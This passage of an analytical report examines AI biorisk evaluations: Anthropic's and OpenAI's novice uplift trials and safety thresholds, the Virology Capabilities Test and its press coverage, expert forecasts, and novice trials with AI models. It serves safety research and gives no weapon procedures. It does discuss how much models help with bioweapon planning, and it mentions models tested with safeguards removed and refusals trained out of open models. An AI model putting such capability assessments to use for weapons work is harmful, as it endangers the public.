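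Outsiders could check little beyond that arithmetic, because Anthropic withheld the number of experts, the questions and the scores, which it considered "highly sensitive". They could not tell whether Anthropic's finding about the present was right, though the company had stated it modestly. Nevertheless, in January 2024 OpenAI cited statements from Anthropic, alongside the MIT exercises, when it described what earlier research had found.

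### Plans written with and without Claude

Anthropic eventually ran the comparison it had called for, and in March 2025 its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported that the company's latest model had provided "some amount of uplift" to novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in reality, and the company concluded that its models could not "reliably guide" a malicious novice through the key practical steps.

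Anthropic published the scores in the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). In each trial, participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group used the internet, and the others also used Claude. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the main steps. Anthropic recruited most participants through outside firms, though one trial used its own employees.

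| Model | Participants | Internet only | Internet and Claude | Ratio | Plans without a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | External, number not given | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff, number not given | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | External, 8–10 per group | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | External, 8–10 per group | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | None |

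Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shared a control group, so the May trial had between 24 and 30 participants in all.

"Some amount of uplift" was a mild description of scores that had doubled. The conclusion that Claude could not reliably guide a novice matched the data, since nobody in either group produced a workable plan. The employee with the highest score reached 91 percent, but that plan still had a critical failure. The scores measure how much of a plan was right, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that Claude made anyone 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

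However, zero workable plans from eight or ten Claude users is weak evidence. If each user had a probability *p* of writing a workable plan, all *n* users would fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above 31 percent for eight users, or 26 percent for ten. The trial therefore could not rule out that one novice in four would have written a workable plan with Opus 4.

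It is also unclear which of the models had their safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants used the model "with safeguards removed". But in a chart note to the March post, the company described only one of the versions as less likely to refuse harmful requests, and said that some employees had used the released version of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refusals may therefore have lowered some scores, as they did for some of RAND's teams.

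### A threshold of 2.8

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's abilities to a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stricter safeguards than the last. ASL-3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-4, as the company defined it in 2025, applied to a model that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

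For the planning trials, Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It did not publish the threat analysis behind these numbers. It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, and described using similar thresholds for both as cautious.

No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, in the May trial. Control participants scored 25 percent, so a group of Claude users with perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 4. The Anthropic card for Opus 4 gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. This seems to correspond to an attainable target, the average score of 80 percent that the company had set in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

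The lower threshold corresponded to an average score of 70 percent, and Opus 4's users averaged 63. The uncertainty around that seven-point gap is unclear because Anthropic did not define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If they are already 95 percent margins of error, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. In both cases, the true ratio could have been above or below 2.8.

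The grading also added uncertainty. When Deloitte applied an updated rubric to the earlier trial, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, although the model and the participants' plans had not changed. That drop was twice the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the threshold.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed with a ratio of 2.1, but if its groups were also about this small, the interval for either of its two trials would have extended past 2.8 as well. Pooling the trials would lower the upper limit to about 2.7. The company had other reasons for its decision at the time, including the critical failures. It also warned in the same card that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing ASL-3 safeguards, a forecast that came true within three months.

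### Precaution is not a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a "precautionary decision". It said it could confidently rule out ASL-4 but "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3".

The company distinguishes between tests that can rule a danger out and tests that can establish it. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is probably safe in that respect, but a good score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the test may be much easier than the real task. Establishing the danger takes a harder test, usually with human participants. Opus 4 did too well on the rule-out tests for the company to rule the danger out, and the human trial was too small and its result too close to settle the matter.

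It can be rational to act long before the danger is likely. Suppose that a dangerous model released without extra safeguards would cause harm *H* on average, that the safeguards would prevent it, and that they cost *C*. A developer who wants to minimise the expected loss should add them whenever the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the potential harm is 100 times the cost of safeguards, adding them is justified at any probability of harm above 1 percent. Outsiders who know only that a developer added safeguards therefore can't tell whether it thought the danger was 2 percent or 90 percent likely.

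The rest of the evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Deloitte's experts noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process and errors elsewhere that would have stopped many attackers. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, which was no better than older versions and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. But on one of two long virology tasks, the best of its five attempts scored 0.83, and Anthropic had stated that a score above 0.80 would count towards ruling ASL-3 in. Under that criterion, Anthropic could have made a slightly stronger statement about this one test than "could not rule out".

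Summaries can easily present the decision as a finding. Longterm Wiki, summarising TIME magazine's report on the launch, wrote that the model "demonstrated concerning bio-risk capabilities" in safety tests. Anthropic had shown higher scores and was concerned that it could no longer rule out the capability. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* has a more lurid headline but is fairer, quoting both the increased risk and the critical errors.

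Anthropic's language has since become firmer. In February 2026, as Transformer reported, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Opus 4 had the same level of protection, but Anthropic's stated reason then was that it could not rule out such capabilities.

### OpenAI: from "mild" to "High" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology, the level in its own risk framework for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

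OpenAI's High classification was a decision about how to treat a new model under uncertainty. It was not a trial result that could be compared with the "mild uplift" the company had reported for GPT-4 eighteen months earlier, and OpenAI could have made the same decision after an inconclusive trial of the new model. The classification does show that the company had become less willing to rely on the absence of proof that a model was dangerous, which was sensible because models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

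In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to "create severe biological harm". A model on the cusp of an ability does not yet have it, so the phrase means less than many readers will assume, though it sounds more alarming than "High". It also leaves unclear how far the model was from the threshold, and could describe one that would cross it in a month or one that would stay just below it for two years. Without a test score, the phrase is a forecast that later evidence could hardly contradict.

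### Newer cards, harder questions

Once a model has ASL-3 safeguards, further evidence that it helps novices changes little for the developer, so Anthropic turned to testing whether its models help people who are already trained. It ran a virology trial aimed at ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Doctoral-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

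For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test whether the model could act as a specialist in virology and microbiology. They found it useful for fast, broad research, but it invented references, flattered its users and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. The company estimated that the model's help to attackers remained below ASL-4, but said it might lower some tacit-knowledge barriers. In automated testing, however, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed the rule-out threshold on all six computational biology tasks, whereas Opus 4 had been clearly below it on four. The case for "below ASL-4" therefore depended more on expert opinion and on a risk model that outsiders cannot inspect.

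Secondary accounts of the next human trial, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), differ on the results. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the system card, gives scores from 0.27 for the control group up to 0.68, with an average of at least four critical failures per plan. Another account gives scores of 0.37 and 0.64 and reports that even the best plans were not fully viable. The ratio between the two scores is about 2.5 in the first account and 1.7 in the second. The figures may refer to different tasks or groups, and both sets need checking against the system card before anyone quotes them.

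Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic assessed under a new version of its policy, adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall judgements of risk, which the company explains in regular Risk Reports. An overall judgement can include evidence that a single score misses, but it is harder to disprove than a claim that a ratio is below 2.8.

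In June 2026 Anthropic was still using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for novel ones. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, the company concluded in its joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied protective measures for both. It also warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

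Other system cards from the same summer are less alarming. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not surpass the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

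Anthropic now classifies new models partly by comparing them with old ones. In the newsletter commentary *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that the company treats Opus 5 as having passed any threshold that it treats earlier models as having passed. thezvi considers this sensible, and it is a sensible safety rule. But it means that a growing list of models with strict safeguards does not represent a growing body of independent evidence, since several entries may stem from one uncertain decision. The rule is also a practical response to the pace of releases. By 2 October 2026, the date of its latest model report (Anthropic, 2026), the company had released at least seven models since late May, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A new human trial for each, with enough participants to be informative, would be hard to complete before the next release.

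### What critics say about the tests

Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. In early 2023 they had mostly scored below human experts. A test this easy for every new model can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Epoch AI also doubted that some of these tests measured practical laboratory knowledge, because their designers had made them to help models "unlearn" hazardous information. Anthropic had reached a similar view of one such benchmark and, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stopped using it to rule out danger.

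The planning trials avoid some of these problems because they involve people and a long task, but they are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a published trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published human trials in 2024, so the comparison presumably counted only recent models. Anthropic has faced so much detailed criticism partly because it published a trial.

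One critic in an online discussion, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, welcomed the precise thresholds in the system card but asked why the company's policy did not contain them. The policy refers only to significant help for people with basic training, and Anthropic wrote there that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Keeping the numbers out of the policy lets the company correct a bad test without rewriting its commitments, but also lets it change the threshold after seeing a model's results. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and it would have had little reason to, since it chose the stricter option.

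According to gentic.news, gaps in measurement create a bias towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. If crossing requires positive evidence and nobody has a good test for novel weapons, the answer will be "not crossed" whatever the model can do. The argument is sound, but its practical effect depends on what a developer does by default when it is uncertain. Uncertainty led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4 but to conclude that the CB-2 threshold had not been crossed, although it reportedly added protections anyway.

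The companies defend their secrecy mainly by arguing that test questions, detailed results and even some thresholds could help an attacker. Anthropic says it shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test the models before release. Governments also restrict information. The US agency that tests Claude for nuclear risks gives Anthropic only high-level results, and in the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted by Transformer, Anthropic attributed its limited understanding of real attackers partly to "information access restrictions".

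These are good reasons to withhold a rubric that lists the steps towards a weapon, but they don't explain why the cards leave out the group sizes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the meaning of the ± signs, or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. Private reviews also don't fully replace publication. Science|Business observed in 2023 that no independent body was checking the developers' work. By 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had spent a week testing Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's account of that work covered what the centre had assessed and gave no results.

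### Did the forecast come true?

In Amodei's favor, events moved in the direction he predicted and at about the speed he predicted. In July 2023, Anthropic thought the effects were probably small. By the summer of 2025, when the first two years of his forecast had passed, both Anthropic and OpenAI were treating a model as potentially dangerous in the hands of novices. In June 2026, a month before the third year ended, Anthropic reportedly judged that a model had met its threshold for known weapons. In the human trials, novices with Opus 4 also wrote plans that scored far higher than the control group's.

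The case against is that these milestones are mostly decisions by Anthropic, which also made the forecast, and rest on data it has largely not published. In the results Anthropic did publish from novices, every plan contained a critical failure, which is hard to reconcile with a model that fills in all the missing pieces. The published trials also tested only written plans, while the technical capability in Amodei's forecast may well include laboratory work.

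The evidence supports the direction of Amodei's forecast, but its strong form, "all the missing pieces", has not been tested. Amodei has not said that the forecast has come true. In an essay from early 2026, quoted by Transformer, he still worried that AI would give "intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and added that it might also let experts do more damage than before.

Anthropic could narrow the disagreement without revealing anything dangerous. Its experts in 2023 must have had some list of the steps that models could not yet fill in, or "missing pieces" would have had no definite meaning. Without naming the steps, the company could publish how many were on that list and how many a 2026 model completes correctly with its safeguards removed.

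## A benchmark in the news: the Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic's list of missing steps is private, so outsiders can't count how many of them newer models fill in. A public comparison on a related question came out in April 2025, when the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in a paper by Jasper Götting and colleagues. Models and virologists answered the same kind of questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the best model scored about twice as high as the virologists. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that all the leading developers have since cited SecureBio's benchmarks in their system cards or risk frameworks.

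### Who wrote the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was made. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

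The final test has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image, because virologists often have to interpret results visually. SecureBio left out general molecular biology. It also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous, so the test does not directly measure how well models answer questions about the most dangerous methods.

SecureBio removed questions that a web search could answer, which made the test harder and more interesting but also affects the comparison with people. The virologists who later took the test could use the internet, but the questions on which it would have helped most were already gone. The scores therefore apply to the hardest part of troubleshooting and do not measure how often an ordinary search would solve a real laboratory problem.

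### Six statements about a loaf of bread

Each question lists four to ten statements. To get the mark, a person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. An invented question about baking shows how this affects scores: "A loaf has come out dense, with a pale crust and a gummy centre. Which of these statements are correct?"

1. The oven may have been too cool.
2. The dough may have needed more time to rise.
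3. The yeast may have been old.
4. A longer bake would help to dry out the centre.
5. More water in the dough would make the centre less gummy.
6. Slicing the loaf straight from the oven would make the centre less gummy.

The first four statements are correct. A baker who picks only the first, second and fourth, because in her experience the yeast is never the problem, scores zero despite judging five of the six statements correctly. Someone who has never baked and picks all six also scores zero.

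If a good baker judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another, she gets the whole question right with a probability of

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The calculation also works backwards. The table gives the accuracy per statement that would produce the VCT's two best-known scores, 22.1 percent for the experts and 43.8 percent for OpenAI's o3 model, if all questions had the same number of statements and all statements were equally hard:

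| Statements per question | Score from random guessing | Accuracy per statement behind 22.1% | Accuracy per statement behind 43.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 69% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 78% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 86% | 92% |

These figures are only rough, because real questions vary in difficulty and mistakes tend to cluster. But they show that an expert can score 22.1 percent while judging most statements correctly, and that a model can double that score by being somewhat more reliable on each statement. The scoring rule is defensible, since one wrong decision can ruin an experiment, and it applies equally to people and models. But a newspaper reader who sees "22.1%" will probably assume the experts did badly.

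### What the 94 percent compares

SecureBio gave each expert questions from the areas in which they said they were most competent. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), none of the experts had helped write or review the questions they received. The experts averaged 22.1 percent. On the whole benchmark, o3 scored 43.8 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6 percent.

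Those averages come from different sets of questions, because virologists were not expected to answer all 322. The third well-known figure, that o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts, is the fairer comparison because SecureBio compared each expert's score with o3's on only the questions that expert had answered. The figure counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it does not show how large the gaps were. It also doesn't mean that o3 answered 94 percent of the questions correctly, or that it would outperform 94 percent of virologists at their jobs.

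*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything they found helpful except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues matters because it meant the test compared the models with specialists who lacked one of their usual resources. A virologist, writing SecureBio's own account, recalls that as a doctoral student he would take pictures of his cells to several colleagues when he was stuck.

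SecureBio's account does not include how many experts took the test or how they were paid. Payment could matter because experts paid a bonus for correct answers have more reason to use the full half hour than experts paid a flat fee. The number of experts can be estimated from the published percentages. SecureBio and AI Frontiers together report that six models outperformed 53, 67, 75, 81, 89 and 94 percent of the experts. If every expert counts once and nobody tied with a model, the smallest group that can produce all six figures is 36, and the next smallest is 64. If there were 36 experts, o3 beat 34 and lost to two. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar virologists it would beat would then be about 81 to 99 percent, so the main result does not depend on a lucky sample.

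The two accounts differ on two details, neither of which affects the result. AI Frontiers mentions 57 virologists, while SecureBio mentions 68 contributors, and AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile.

### "In the lab"

TIME reported the story first, in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The article gave the correct scores, along with interviews and Chow's own interpretation of the results. The table separates these three because they are easy to confuse.

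| Statement in TIME | What it is |
|---|---|
| Virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas, o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% | Data |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions | Data |
| Models are getting "a concerning amount of practical knowledge" | Inference by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety |
| Virtually anyone now has access to an AI virology expert that might walk them through making a bioweapon | Inference by Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author, in TIME's paraphrase |
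| Models outperform virologists in "problem-solving in wet labs" | TIME's description |
| People with bad intentions can now have models walk them through creating viruses, without the usual training | TIME's own conclusion |

The words "in the lab" overstated the findings. Neither the models nor the virologists handled samples for the test. Chow also wrote that there had previously been no major study of models' ability "to actually conduct virology lab work", which implies that this was one. It would have been more accurate to say that models did better at answering written questions about laboratory problems. Readers could work this out from Donoughe's description of the questions later in the article.

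Part of the exaggeration started close to the researchers, as it did with the MIT classroom exercise. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used a similar phrase, writing that models outperform most experts "in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs". They specified troubleshooting, but a reporter could easily miss that qualification.

Donoughe's point about access is partly true, since anyone could use the models, often for free. But the test included no inexperienced users and left out the material that SecureBio considered most hazardous. It also consisted of separate questions, while making a weapon would involve a long series of connected steps. Donoughe argued for caution because a model "might" guide someone through those steps, which is a reasonable worry. In its own paragraph on bad-faith actors, TIME described this possibility as a present ability. Immediately afterwards,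 it quoted Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who was speaking of the future and expected that far more people, with far less preparation, "will be able to manage and manipulate viruses".

TIME's print version, *New Lab Partner*, had a milder headline than the online story but warned of "catastrophic" bioweapons rather than "deadly" ones. The technology site eWeek reported that AI had outperformed virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks", the same error as in TIME's online headline. It also said, correctly, that GPT-4o surpassed most virologists, though AI Frontiers puts the share at only 53 percent. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, was one of the more accurate summaries, referring to "lab troubleshooting tests".

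The companies' response was also reported in stronger terms as the story spread. The researchers had sent their results to the main developers months before publication. TIME reported that xAI responded with a framework in which it said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards in future versions of its Grok model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported that, as a result of the paper, xAI "has added new safeguards".

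### From a test score to "orders of magnitude"

Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves made the boldest claim, that publicly available models with these skills "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". They argued that risk depends on how many people have the skills, how many of those intend harm, and how severe the harm would be. A few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skills so far. If hundreds of millions of people can get them from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release rises accordingly.

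The multiplication is valid, but it assumes that anyone with access to a model has a virologist's skills. Suppose there are 300 skilled people and 300 million chatbot users. If the chatbot brings one user in 10,000 up to the necessary level, it adds 30,000 skilled people, roughly a hundredfold increase. If it does so for one in 10 million, it adds 30, an increase of 10 percent. The conclusion depends on that fraction, which the VCT doesn't measure. Hendrycks and Hiscott concede that no freely available model could create and release a virus for a user with no expertise. They reply that models can add to the risk long before that point, which is true, but it doesn't establish how much risk they add.

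Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite two other benchmarks on laboratory procedures. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78 percent and human experts 79. On the harder BioLP-bench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34 percent and experts 38. In the same month, models were therefore well ahead of specialists on one troubleshooting test and slightly behind them on two others. Hendrycks and Hiscott summarise results on biology benchmarks as a whole as "near expert level", which fits this evidence better than "outsmarts".

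### Does a right answer show tacit knowledge?

SecureBio designed the VCT to test knowledge found "in lab meetings and hallway conversations" and seldom in textbooks. Its researchers were surprised that models had so much of it. In their view, each answer in the key represents a consensus among a few virologists, and models are good at finding that consensus because they have absorbed fragments of it from papers, online forums and patents. Götting told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because they cannot hold all the "disparate pieces of information" in their heads without connecting them to years of experience.

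The low expert scores invite an obvious objection. If specialists agree with the key on only about a fifth of the questions in their own fields, the key may be no more than the opinion of a few colleagues. The models' scores are a good reply. A model that knew nothing about the subject would match a key of six statements less than 2 percent of the time, and a model with general knowledge but a key full of personal quirks would not do much better. o3 matched it on 44 percent of the questions. The key must therefore mostly record something that other virologists have also written down somewhere. (SecureBio did notice a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it, and wondered how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable yardstick.)

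But the same reply limits what the test can show. If a model can learn something from text and a virologist can put it into a list of statements, then it can be written down, even if people rarely do so. Tacit knowledge in the stricter sense also includes what people can't write down, such as a steady hand or a feeling for when cells look unhealthy. The VCT gives good evidence that rarely written knowledge is less of a barrier than many people assumed, but almost no evidence about knowledge that can't be written down.

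The questions also supply information that a beginner would have to gather in the lab. Whoever wrote them had already noticed that something was wrong, taken a usable picture and picked out the relevant conditions. A beginner may not notice the problem until weeks later, or may describe the wrong one. SecureBio accepts this "to some degree". It answers that manuals, tutorials and the same chatbots can bring a beginner to the point of needing an expert's advice, and that the VCT covers exactly the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, because every question starts after the beginner's hardest task, noticing and describing the problem, has been done.

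Other sceptics think laboratory skill is only part of the problem. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gave Transformer the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made a chemical weapon in the 1990s but didn't work out where and how to release it. A virology test doesn't measure this operational side, which Götting agrees is less well understood.

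After SecureBio's virologists had finished the benchmark, the organisation asked some of them whether a model with these scores would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not use language models in their work at the time, so their answers were informed guesses rather than reports of experience.

Donoughe has since been more cautious in print than he was in TIME's paraphrase. In February 2026 he and Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, called it "an open question" how performance on benchmarks translates into real-world risk. Only trials with people can show whether benchmark performance translates even into better answers from people who use the models.

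### Later scores

Scores have continued to rise, though less sharply than the 2025 coverage might suggest. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 percent on the VCT, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's model a score of about 54 percent. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page, which collects reported scores, lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 61 percent. That page classes the VCT as a text benchmark, so this figure may leave out the questions with images.

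SecureBio released a revised version of the test in July 2026, with 279 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the 107 that need no image, together with three of SecureBio's other benchmarks, to compare 13 models whose weights anyone can download:

| Benchmark | Questions | Expert reference score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, revised, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
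| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The gap between models and experts is far too large to be chance, but small differences between models could be. With 107 questions, a score of 56 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so scores of 52 and 56 percent are very little evidence of which model knows more virology. A score can also understate what a model knows, because on the first three tests a refusal gets the same mark as a wrong answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers were generally weak at detailing the conditions under which they had obtained their models' answers, which makes it hard to compare scores from different companies.

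The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a model built for programming that roughly equalled the human experts on the VCT's original text questions, even though it performed at or below the level of other open models. This can be read as alarming, since expert-level answers are now available free from a programming tool, or as a sign that the expert score is a low bar. Both readings have some merit. High-scoring models have clearly become more widely available since TIME's story. In April 2025, the model with the record score belonged to a company that could add safeguards to it. The open models in the table score higher on the text questions than o3 did on the original test, although the two versions are not strictly comparable. Users can train the refusals out of an open model, as the 2023 hackathon demonstrated.

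Research on biology benchmarks supports the claim about AI models' knowledge but weakens the claim about their danger. Zhang and colleagues cite RAND's 2025 report *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, along with the VCT and other work, as evidence that models match and sometimes exceed human experts. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in the sciences, describes a comparison of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, in which several models equalled or beat experts on two older tests. A later RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent progress was concentrated in a smaller set of difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", though nobody has checked these tasks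 against actual attempts.

Brent and McKelvey, who had argued that models could already guide motivated users, wanted benchmarks that follow a whole project instead of testing isolated facts. SecureBio has begun building such tests, in which a model uses biological software on its own. According to Mueller and Donoughe, models could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent at applying their knowledge over several steps. A test of separate questions would miss this weakness.

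### What the forecasters expected

Specialists had underestimated how likely the VCT result was, even if parts of the press later overstated it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 percent had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory research.

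One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is a higher standard than beating individuals, and it partly answers the complaint that SecureBio's experts had to work without colleagues. Most participants expected it to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. SecureBio supplied that result, and Donoughe is a co-author of both the test and the survey, so an independent repetition would be welcome. But models now score well above o3, so it is hard to see how the participants' forecast could be correct.

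Models had outscored individual virologists even earlier. SecureBio later calculated that the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. Only weeks before that release, RAND had told its newsletter readers that existing models could not help to plan an attack. Gemini's result does not refute RAND, because planning an attack and troubleshooting an experiment are different tasks. But for 14 months the public discussion of what models knew was out of date, because nobody had yet published a test that could measure that knowledge.

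The survey also asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent on the assumption that a model matched the top team by early 2026. The survey doesn't support the conclusion that AI has made such an epidemic five times as likely, even though a model has now matched the top team.

For one thing, a conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause and effect. If *q* is the probability that a forecaster gave to an early match, and *r* the risk without one, then consistency requires

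0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Because *r* cannot be negative, *q* can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20 percent. A forecaster who held both median views must therefore have thought an early match unlikely, and probably imagined it happening in a world where AI was advancing much faster in every respect. On learning that a model had reached the mark, the forecaster could raise the risk estimate to 1.5 percent, or could just as coherently decide that the test was easier, or less closely linked to the danger, than it had seemed.

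The survey suggests that the experts may have attached too much weight to the test. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus in the laboratory. That would be far more worrying than a good score on written questions, yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent, slightly lower than for the VCT scenario. Medians from 46 people are imprecise and the scenario involved a specific virus, so the order may mean nothing, but one would expect the laboratory scenario to be rated much riskier. The experts did think that safeguards would help. If developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaking, and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen orders and customers, the estimate for that scenario fell to 0.4 percent, close to its starting level.

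The forecasters therefore clearly underestimated how well AI would do on the test, while their risk figures remain opinions that no VCT result can confirm. Experts sometimes overestimate AI too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute asked another group in 2026 to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial with novices. Most of the group expected the models to be more useful than they were.

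## Trials with novices, on screen and in the laboratory

In February 2026, two research teams published trials, about a week apart, of what novices can do with AI models that outscore virologists. Zhang and colleagues gave novices hard biology questions and computer tasks, and those who could use the models did far better than those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, and the models made no significant difference to how many completed the main tasks. Participants in the two trials used much the same models.

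### Fifty-seven novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues, a team largely from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited two kinds of novice. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six written benchmarks over two months. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on two sets of longer computer tasks, typically one task each. The researchers classed all 57 as biology novices based on what they said about their backgrounds.

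The ten alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own control. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to a single condition. With models, participants could consult o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others, and compare their answers. Without models, they could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question on most of the written sets to 13 hours for the longest task.

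Novices with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The size of the gap varied a great deal, as these four results show:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
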